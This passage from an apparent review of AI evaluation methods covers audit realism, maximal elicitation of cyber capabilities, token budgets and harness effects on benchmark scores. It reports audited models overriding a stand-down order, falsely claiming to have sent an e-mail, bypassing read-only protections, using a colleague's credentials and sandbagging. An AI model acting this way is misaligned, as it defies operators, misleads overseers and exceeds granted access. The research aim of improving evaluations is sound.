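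Across 149 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained hard to fool, though their rates rose from 2% to 7% and from 1% to 6%, respectively. Concerning behaviour increased in three models and decreased in GPT-5.5.

Ahlqvist and colleagues read transcripts to find out why. The audits had changed in much the same way for every model, becoming longer, more gradual and less openly harmful, but the models reacted differently. In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and found that managers were hiding breaches. It alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down after being told that a false report would be submitted in an hour. In the refined version, nobody had breached a limit and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the proper channel and left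 the decision to management.

Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern. As a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market, it refused a blunt request for MDMA nine times. When the system prompt read like that of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer, it searched the listings and returned a ranked table of sellers, but withdrew its help one turn later. In long office workflows, Opus 4.8 sometimes reported sending an e-mail when it had no tool to do so.

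The experiment can't show that three of the models behave worse once they stop suspecting a test, because critique refinement also changed what the target had to respond to. A disguised request is harder to refuse than a blunt one, even for a model that doesn't suspect a test. The audits also drifted from their seed instructions, most of all for GPT-5.5, where the judges' score for following the instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The gains in realism and GPT-5.5's fall in concerning behaviour both held when the team looked only at scenarios with little drift.

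Even so, the artificial scenarios here made GPT-5.5 look worse and Sonnet 4.6 look better, which is a problem for anyone who relies on crude simulations. Evaluators could allow for a bias that always made models look better than they are, but no single correction works for both of these models.

### The auditor has affordances too

In an automated audit, both the auditor and the target have tools, and the auditor's tools also affect the score. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding agents with three sets of resources for the auditor. In one condition, the auditor had nothing extra. In another, it could browse a real codebase, a small open-source program that checks database scripts for security problems. In the third, it could read transcripts of the target's earlier attempts at a related benchmark. In each condition, the auditor used what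 it had to create the target's situation.

With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the average reward-hacking score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 on a scale of 1 to 10 when the auditor had the codebase. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target, it fell from 3.9 to 1.8. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, the scores were already below 2 without the codebase, so they could not fall much.

The benchmark transcripts had the opposite effect, raising the score for all four pairs of models, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But the auditor had also received the benchmark's abstract, to explain the transcripts. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, they got most of the increase. The increase apparently came more from the abstract's description of how a model might cheat than from the target's transcripts.

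They offer two explanations for the effect of the codebase. It may confine the auditor to a setting where cheating is hard to provoke, or the target may cheat less when the work looks real. The judges' realism ratings can't show which is right. Realism rose clearly only in the two pairs where reward hacking fell, which fits the second explanation, but an auditor constrained by a real project would produce the same pattern.

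Slater and colleagues also reran the five scenarios of Kissane and colleagues with that team's folder of material. Reward hacking again fell in three of the four pairs when the Slater team's judges scored it from 1 to 10, but the change was not significant with the original yes-or-no grader. The earlier finding that realism made no difference may therefore be partly due to a coarse grader, though the studies also used different models. Neither resource had a consistent effect on harmful requests or on sycophancy (here, backing a bad code change because the user insists).

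In the harmful-request audits, GPT-5.6 Sol could be tested only when it had a codebase. Without one, its provider blocked its calls as a possible cybersecurity risk.

Making a test more realistic can also hide the opportunity to misbehave that the test depends on. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that sends implausible moves back to the auditor for rewriting, and revised the seed instructions. Together, these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3% in relative terms. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic concluded that this was likely because some models missed the bait, which now came later and sat among mundane material, and a score that falls for that reason is not evidence of better character.

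### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, start from a real coding session in SWE-Chat, a public collection, so the auditor doesn't have to invent most of the session. A model chooses a natural place to cut it. The auditor then plays the user and supplies the tool results for at most three exchanges with the target, steering towards one chosen situation. The judges read the real part for context but score only what happens after the cut.

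Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the targets in 900 audits built on 100 sessions. Realism was measured for 90 of these audits, based on ten sessions, by comparing them with a separate set of real transcripts. The audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that Petri built from scratch for the same situations. The target raised the possibility that it was in a test in five of the 900 audits, roughly the same rate as in untouched sessions, where this happened once in 100.

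These are the best realism results of any method here, but the judge saw the real opening along with the simulated ending. A largely genuine transcript should look genuine, and differences between the sessions accounted for 92% of the variance in win rate. This advantage is legitimate because the target also sees the real opening and has the same reasons to believe it. But the results don't measure how realistic the auditor would remain over fifty exchanges. The setup also falls short of typical conditions. Lim and Neo used a short imitation of Claude Code's prompt, had no working sandbox behind the tools and did not give the auditor full access to the project. The openings came from Claude models, but none of the targets was a Claude model.

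Most of the behaviour in these audits was mundane. When the user only asked questions about the code, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 audits, against 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the target's own login failed and a colleague's credentials were in a nearby file, the targets used them in 1 to 6 of 100 audits. That rate may be low partly because some targets never ran a command that would have revealed the credentials.

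When a file they had to edit turned out to be read-only, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each got round the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 audits. Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a project rule, of the kind developers keep in a file called CLAUDE.md, against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still got round the protection 13 times.

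### Whose use is typical?

A problem for the whole approach is that typical use varies, as the read-only file also shows. Some developers write such a rule into their projects and others don't. For two of the three models, this difference moved the result from around 90% to zero. An evaluator who reports one number for "typical use" has therefore chosen one kind of user without saying so. Testing a sample of real configurations would be better, but the evaluator would then have to decide how much weight to give each one.

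The available samples of real use are narrow, and nearly all of them are coding. Kissane and colleagues compared their audits with the first author's Claude Code sessions, or with a mixed set of Claude Code sessions and public chat transcripts. Souly and colleagues used their institute's records. Kissane and colleagues also tried showing the auditor real users' messages to make simulated chat users more convincing, but this produced no substantial improvement.

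Typical conditions also go out of date. Vendors revise their coding agents from month to month, so a harness copied from Claude Code gradually stops matching the current product. DISH avoids this by running the product itself, but its audits from spring and autumn may then have used different prompts and tools. A minimal test has a clear advantage here because its setup can stay the same.

The most important objection is that a model in a rare and dangerous situation has good reason to suspect a test, even if every tool is genuine. Few people, for example, will ever ask a coding agent to work beside an unlocked shutdown script. Souly and colleagues reply that if the same situation arose in real use, the model would be suspicious there too, so the test would still represent it fairly. Kissane and colleagues provide some support for this reply. Their judge rated real but harmful chat requests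 as less realistic than ordinary ones, and two Claude models voiced suspicion of a test in about 1% of their newly generated replies to such requests.

The reply works only if the model is equally suspicious in both places. A simulation adds its own clues to those in the task, so a model that is already fairly sure it is being tested may become certain when it sees a botched tool result. On this view, realistic tools still matter in dangerous scenarios, though they can't make the scenario look ordinary. Nobody has measured well how much the remaining difference affects behaviour.

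### How far to trust the win rate

Much of the evidence for realistic tools rests on the win rate, which depends heavily on the model acting as judge. In a supplementary experiment, Ahlqvist and colleagues ran standard Petri on much the same scenarios with three Claude models, each judging its own audits. The win rate was 66% for Haiku 4.5, 12% for Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Opus 4.7. The most likely reason for the drop is that stronger models are better at spotting audits. A method that fools this year's model may rarely fool the next one, and the 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues obtained with Sonnet 4.5 is not comparable with DISH's 3% for Opus 4.8.

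The win rate also depends on the comparison transcripts, which usually number between 20 and 50. When the judge compared each re-created coding session with the original of the same task, DISH improved the win rate for Sonnet 4.6. When the judge compared each one with all 50 originals, DISH lowered the rate from 31.3% to 25.9%. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found cases in which the judge's preferences were circular, so the measure does not yield a consistent ranking.

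Lim and Neo handle this best. They measure the real source session and the audit that continues it in the same way, then report the difference. This cancels some of the error that comes from the judge's quirks and from an unusual comparison set.

For some purposes, a less convincing test is more useful. Ahlqvist and colleagues used roughly as much compute as critique refinement takes to run longer audits instead, allowing the auditor 235 turns rather than 30 and unlimited restarts. For all three models they tried, the worst of the resulting conversations was on average more concerning but less realistic than the critique-refined audit. An evaluator looking for the worst a model will do may accept less realism, at least while models rarely seem to behave better because they think they are being tested.

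## The case for every tool that could help

A company deciding whether to release a model has to consider the most determined person who might misuse it. That person will try many prompts and use tools that help, such as a debugger. If evaluators stop after one prompt or withhold such tools to keep a comparison fair, a low score may only reflect the limits of their test, and the company may release a model that is more dangerous than it believes.

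A test that understates a model's danger can do more harm than one that overstates it. Overstating the danger leads the company to pay for safeguards it didn't need and perhaps withhold a useful product. If the test understates the danger, other people may get hurt, and the company can't undo the release if it has published the model's weights.

According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. A test that missed a capability would not have triggered a pause that the policy required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, provides for risk reports and external review. A reviewer who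 sees a low score in such a report needs to know how hard the testers tried to raise it.

Voyager, a 2023 system, is an early example of a model showing an ability that a simple test would have missed. In Voyager, GPT-4 played the video game Minecraft by writing short programs that controlled a character. The system ran the programs and saved the ones that worked in a skill library for GPT-4 to reuse. CeSIA cites this as a case in which an ability became apparent only once the model had suitable tools and scaffolding.

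In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CeSIA, they called their findings preliminary because they had worked with limited affordances and time. This caveat matters most for the tasks the model failed, since it might have succeeded at some of them with more time or better tools.

### Building a maximal test

Most of the work in a maximal test is elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as a series of experiments in which evaluators repeatedly change part of the test and check the results. Too little elicitation misses abilities the model has, while elicitation that fits the test too closely exaggerates them. The network says many of its practices also apply to tests of AI agents, and it refers readers to other documents on those tests, including an example protocol from METR,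 a research non-profit.

An evaluator starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how they would do it and what resources they would have. Suppose the evaluator worries that a criminal gang could use an AI model to find flaws in popular software, such as the date library that crashes on 29 February, and exploit them to break into companies. The evaluator has to decide how skilled the gang is, how much it can spend and what kind of access to the AI model it has.

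Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tries to approximate everything that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model. It tests with the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it planned to release the weights, it would also fine-tune the model, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

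Next, the evaluator supplies tools, which for the gang might include the library's source code and documentation, a debugger, a scanner for known flaws and a web browser. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), goes beyond tools to techniques such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, choosing the best of several answers and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

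The evaluator also has to deal with refusals, because a model that declines to attack a server gets the same score as one that doesn't know how. OpenAI accepts that it may need a separate variant of the model for these tests. Using a variant changes the model under test, but an attacker might find a way around the refusals, and an evaluator who leaves them in place is assuming otherwise.

Then there is the budget, for both tokens and attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

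1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 30% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, someone who can try three times has about a 66% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7³ = 0.657).

This calculation can mislead when the 30% is an average over many tasks. If the model always solves three tasks in ten and never solves the other seven, extra attempts add nothing. Real-world attempts may not be independent either. A failed break-in can set off an alarm, and the victim may fix the vulnerability before the second attempt.

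After the first results, the evaluator reads the transcripts of failed runs to find out what went wrong. The model may have misread the instructions, put its answer in the wrong format or avoided part of the task without saying so. The evaluator can often fix such problems with a clearer prompt or a better tool. If the model fails to recognise a security flaw even when shown the faulty line, it probably lacks the skill. The network asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

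All this revision risks fitting the set-up to the test. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 25 tasks, and every prompt gives a 30% chance of solving each task. If the prompts' results are independent of one another, the best-scoring prompt will, on average, solve nearly half of those tasks but only about 30% of new ones.

The network therefore recommends splitting the tasks into three non-overlapping sets. Evaluators use perhaps two to five tasks to explore how the model behaves, about 70–80% to tune prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. They should not look at this last set during tuning. However, the final set can be small. With a suite of 60 tasks, it would contain only 12 to 18, too few for a precise estimate.

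### Attacking a simulated company

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a test with generous conditions. The test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI directed the model to carry out the attack, gave it network access and allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

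AISI later received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

On its own, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, luck would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial systems, provides better evidence. The newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first never completed it.

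AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model it tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have recorded no completions, and a reader might have concluded that models could not yet carry out such attacks.

### What larger budgets reveal

Working with the security company Irregular, AISI found the same problem on smaller hacking tasks in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

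AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would need another 50 million tokens per attempt. Further gains become expensive, but at the 50-million-token limit AISI still paid only about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive run.

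An attacker on a budget might care more about cost per success, a measure Irregular proposed. It is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, one success costs about $33. As an evaluator raises the token limit, cost per success tends to fall at first because more attempts succeed. Later it rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The token limit that minimizes cost per success is sensible for studying an attacker on a budget, but it can be too low for studying a government agency that will pay for rare successes.

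Larger token budgets also change how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates models' 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that it can complete 80% of the time. AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the most capable models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Across the past year's models, the upward trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

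The 14-hour estimate is less reliable than the 2-hour one. When AISI described its suite in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task took 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more. Any estimate above 12 hours would have to extend a fitted curve past the longest task. AISI also reported that, without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. It kept the cap for its long-running trend so that it could compare models over time, while acknowledging that this understated what they could do.

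*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether larger budgets help on tasks other than hacking. It tested six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual amount. When the context filled up, the software replaced earlier parts with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers to each task, but the run ended early if it kept giving the same one.

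Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones. But on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, AISI reports that every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The institute suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

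### What ten runs can rule out

A safety decision often depends on failures, but even a run of ten proves less than it seems to. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with ten failures at 95% confidence, set the chance of ten failures equal to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

A model that succeeds on 26% of attempts would still fail every attempt in about one out of twenty ten-attempt tests. Someone who made three independent attempts with it would succeed at least once about 59% of the time.

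An evaluator needs 59 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5%. At $10 per run, that costs an affordable $590 for a single task, but the total rises quickly for a large suite or for attacks that take 100 million tokens per attempt.

Three successes in ten runs is also an imprecise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the chance of at least one success in three independent attempts could be anywhere from about 19% to 96%. The earlier figure of 66% assumes a true rate of 30%, which ten runs do not establish.

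More runs reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. If the harness lacks an important tool, 59 failures merely show that the model rarely succeeds without it.

### How a maximal score can be too low

Whether a maximal test provides an upper bound depends on what it is meant to bound. If that is the best result anyone could get from the model on the same tasks, the test can't overstate it, apart from luck and overfitting, because someone has actually obtained every success it records. But the test can easily understate it. OpenAI therefore treats any one-off elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on capabilities that may emerge in real use.

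Better tools may arrive after the test. AISI lists several changes that can raise a model's capabilities after release, such as links to new software, a longer context window or access to fine-tuning. Outside developers may also release a better agent framework or find a new way round the safeguards. The developer may change the weights before release, so a test of an early checkpoint can miss an improvement, as the two versions of Mythos Preview suggest.

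The evaluators may also have searched too little. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, they haven't found the maximum. They may not have found it even if the score has levelled off, because, as McFadyen and colleagues point out, a limit on turns, a timeout or poor handling of a full context can also flatten the curve. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple, general methods in their experiment, so their results are a lower bound on what a better-designed harness could achieve. Outside evaluators face a further limit if the company lets them send prompts but not fine-tune the model.

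Evaluators also cannot assume that a new model matches or beats its predecessor on every task. AISI found that newer models did worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An attacker can choose an older model for those tasks, so testing only the latest one may miss an existing danger.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model that fails on purpose gets the same score as one that can't do the task, and giving it a debugger or another 50 million tokens won't help if it isn't trying. A maximal test may even make sandbagging more likely if the unusual tools and obviously dangerous task suggest to the model that it is being tested.

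OpenAI lists sandbagging among the capabilities it is still researching. If it found a model sandbagging, it would either look for an elicitation method that overcomes it or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it had tried. Such an estimate needs evidence from outside the suspect test, such as the model's performance on related tasks where it has less reason to hold back. Further training on worked solutions might also draw out a hidden ability. But if the score rises, the evaluator has to work out whether the model already had the ability or learned it from the training.

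### How it can be too high

The other candidate for an upper bound is the harm someone could do with the model outside the test. A maximal score can overstate this harm, because test conditions may be easier than real ones.

AISI's ranges have no defenders to detect and respond to an intruder, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone has already gained access to them. It can't say whether the model could break into a well-defended network, and plans to find out by building ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses.

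Evaluators may also provide help that no real user would have. McFadyen and colleagues tested two conditions. In one, the model received feedback after each submission on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, a partial score. In the other, it received only confirmation that the software had saved its answer. The feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. Someone who asks a model an expert question because they don't know the answer cannot provide such feedback, so the higher score on the exam does not represent the performance that person would get.

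The same aid is more realistic for hacking. An attacker usually finds out whether an exploit works by trying it, and in AISI's cyber tests the model was told only whether it had completed the task, with no partial credit along the way. Someone following a laboratory procedure is somewhere in between, since an experiment can show whether a step worked but may take weeks and cost a lot of money. A fair maximal test would therefore provide feedback in the form that the person in the threat model could get, with similar delay and expense.

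Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos, and that some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's first results for The Last Ones, 3 of 10 for each model, are consistent with that comparison. But equal scores can't show that either model is harmless. Both may be dangerous, or the benchmarks may be easier than real attacks.

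False alarms do harm too. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work after assessing the cyber capabilities its model Astra might have. Axios reported that many Astra and cyber research jobs were still on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. If the assessment had overstated those capabilities, OpenAI would have delayed that work unnecessarily.

Defenders of maximal testing can reply that evaluators should publish more than the maximum score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, so that readers can see what a well-funded group might achieve and what someone with little money could do. Two models with the same maximum score pose different risks if one needs a huge budget and expert help to break into a network and the other can do it for $10 at a stranger's request.

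### Safety margins and repeated tests

A maximal test can still miss abilities, so a company needs to act before the measured score reaches the level it considers dangerous. In its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

Suppose a company applying such a rule considers a 20% success rate on some attack unacceptable. Ten failures in a row would not be enough to proceed, because the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Fourteen would lower that limit to about 19%. This margin covers bad luck in the sample, but not next year's tools or a model that is deliberately underperforming. The company has to use judgement to allow for those, because they can't be calculated in the same way.

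OpenAI first said that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in its *Preparedness Framework*. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. This meant that Astra, "with the right tools and access", could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A test without tools could not have settled whether Astra met this definition.

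The main way to account for tools that appear after a test is to test again. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reassesses an existing model when it significantly changes how it offers the model, such as by allowing fine-tuning or adding important features, if its earlier report no longer applies. AISI also wants new tests when outside developers find better ways to use a model or get round its safeguards. To know when a test is large enough, AISI is trying to define minimum informative budgets by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. It is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

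These tests are themselves risky, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken into real systems during evaluations. A new result is also useful only if someone can still act on it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict access when a better harness reveals a dangerous ability. Once it has published the weights, it can warn people, but it can't take the model away from those who have already downloaded it. An open release therefore needs a larger initial safety margin.

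## Does a score belong to the model or to the model with its tools?

A score can change a great deal even when the tools stay the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Astra could make the same moves in both, but one harness kept more of its earlier thinking.

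*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The games require no language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with human players, so a model that takes many actions to win loses points.

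### What the two harnesses keep

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model selects which notes to carry forward between moves.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that a model's developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read. It also uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a condensed version.

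| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts, moved Astra's score by up to 45.2 points in the Standard harness but by only 3.2 in the other. An evaluator would therefore conclude that extra reasoning matters a lot in the Standard harness and little in the other, although scores in the other were so close to 100% that they had little room to improve.

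Astra's Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run for each score, so luck may explain part of this, but the reversal is a reason not to treat the Standard column as a clean measure of ability.

A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another to fight and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

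### The dispute over ARC-AGI-3

OpenAI had objected to the official harness before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8%. The company found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

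When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI trains its models with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, so it argues that the official harness tested Sol under conditions unlike those its customers use.

ARC Prize argues for a plain harness because people can put their own intelligence into an elaborate one. The technology news site The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a familiar environment with a handcrafted harness, and 0% in an unfamiliar environment. Much of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who wrote the harness.

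This objection is weaker against OpenAI's two settings. They are general-purpose features, and Astra scored 99.9% on games that ARC Prize does not publish, where a harness with tricks for particular games should have failed. But ARC Prize can't inspect the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so outsiders can't verify part of the mechanism.

The Standard harness also affects the result, which depends partly on how well the model writes notes to itself. Human players remember why they made their last move without writing it down, and in that respect the adapter is closer to the human test. ARC Prize replies, in effect, that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with the notes.

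It is also unclear whether the official harness treated all companies alike. According to The Decoder, one point of dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of API (the connection through which software calls a model) that lacked some of Claude's features. If it did, using the same harness for every company would not have made the conditions equal.

The dispute matters because people compare the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, and its results table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote explains that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores for Astra and Sol come from different tests, and admits that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without saying so.

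ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model scored 30.2% at high reasoning effort. Astra scored 54.8% at the same effort in the Standard harness, so its lead there is 24.6 points instead of 69.7, assuming that ARC Prize did not change the harness between July and September.

Even that lead may disappear in a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the Strands harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and if the run used the public games, the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard score. But if the claim is right, Opus 5 also had far more ability than its official score suggested.

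### How one harness can choose the winner

Suppose that an evaluator tests two models in two harnesses and gets these results, in percentages of tasks solved:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 65 | 62 |

Moving from X to Y helps A by 10 points and hurts B by 3. The difference between these effects is the interaction between model and harness:

(70 − 60) − (62 − 65) = 13 points.

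B would lead by 5 points on a leaderboard that used only harness X, while A would lead by 8 on one that used only Y. Both leaderboards would satisfy the usual requirement for comparable conditions. If each model used its best harness, A would lead 70 to 65.

Which model has the higher average depends on how the harnesses are weighted. A leads by 65 to 63.5 if both count equally, but a company might do most of its work in X. If w is the share of its work done in X, A's expected score is 70 − 10w and B's is 62 + 3w. B becomes the better choice once w exceeds 8/13, or about 62%.

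With no interaction between model and harness, the gap between the models would be the same in both harnesses, and it would be reasonable to credit that gap to the models. Their individual scores would still depend on the harness. A leaderboard can therefore rank models correctly without measuring what any of them could achieve in a better harness.

An evaluator also needs a lot of data to measure an interaction, because the estimate combines the random error in four scores. If each score came from 100 separate tasks, the standard error of the interaction (its typical random error) would be about 9.6 points, so a 13-point result could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks per score, the standard error would be about 3 points. Using the same tasks in all four runs usually reduces it further.

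Scores near 100% also make gains hard to compare. A model that starts at 95% can gain at most 5 points from a better harness, so it may seem to benefit less than a weaker model only because of this limit. The limit can't explain a reversed ranking.

### Six ways to package a shell

ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses give a model different amounts of memory. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tried to keep what coding agents could do as similar as possible while changing how the tools were presented. They compared six versions:

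- The baseline had only a shell.
- The atomic version added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which a shell can already do.
- The search version accepted questions in ordinary language, which a second copy of the model answered by running shell commands.
- The Python version replaced the shell, so the agent had to write a block of code for every action.
- Two further versions added a place to record hypotheses or free-form thoughts.

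Qwen3Coder-30B, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each tried to fix 65 real bugs, ten times in each of six versions, for a total of 11,700 runs. Each model's average success rate was similar across the versions. If Xu and colleagues had reported only that average, they might have concluded that packaging hardly matters.

They also measured how reliably a model could repeat a success. If it succeeds c times in n attempts at a bug, the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n were all successful is

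pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten attempts and k = 9, a bug scores 1 if the model fixed it every time, 0.1 if it failed once and 0 if it failed more often.

On this measure, the atomic tools raised Qwen3Coder's average from 0.020 to 0.094, a 4.7-fold increase. This was the largest gain in the study, but it amounts to going from only 1.3 bugs out of 65 to 6.1. When Xu and colleagues ran 30 attempts per bug, the average rose about 3.2-fold, from 0.027 to 0.087, so the effect looks real, though its size is uncertain. Kimi K2.5 improved only from 0.266 to 0.280 and Sonnet 4.5 from 0.252 to 0.283.

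The likely reason is that Qwen3Coder often made errors in the shell that were rare for the other two models. With the atomic tools, it made 0.19 program-breaking edits per run, down from 1.64, and 0.01 malformed commands, down from 0.96. But it pointed tools at the wrong file or folder more often, 0.97 times per run instead of 0.52, perhaps because the stricter tools reported mistakes that the shell did not.

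The Python version succeeded about as often as the shell version with 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens, because one block of code can do several jobs. Giving every agent the same token limit therefore favors those that work in Python. But Python made Qwen3Coder even less reliable, cutting its score on nine attempts from 0.020 to 0.002.

With only a shell, Kimi K2.5 scored 0.014 higher than Sonnet 4.5 on that measure, a lead too small to be meaningful with 65 bugs. The search version raised Sonnet's score to 0.295 and lowered Kimi's to 0.235. This example shows how a tool that makes one model more reliable can make another less reliable.

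The two note-taking tools made little difference in this study, where every request to the model already included the accumulated history of the run. A notebook is much more useful to a model whose harness discards its reasoning, which may explain the contrast with ARC-AGI-3.

### The same actions as commands or tool calls

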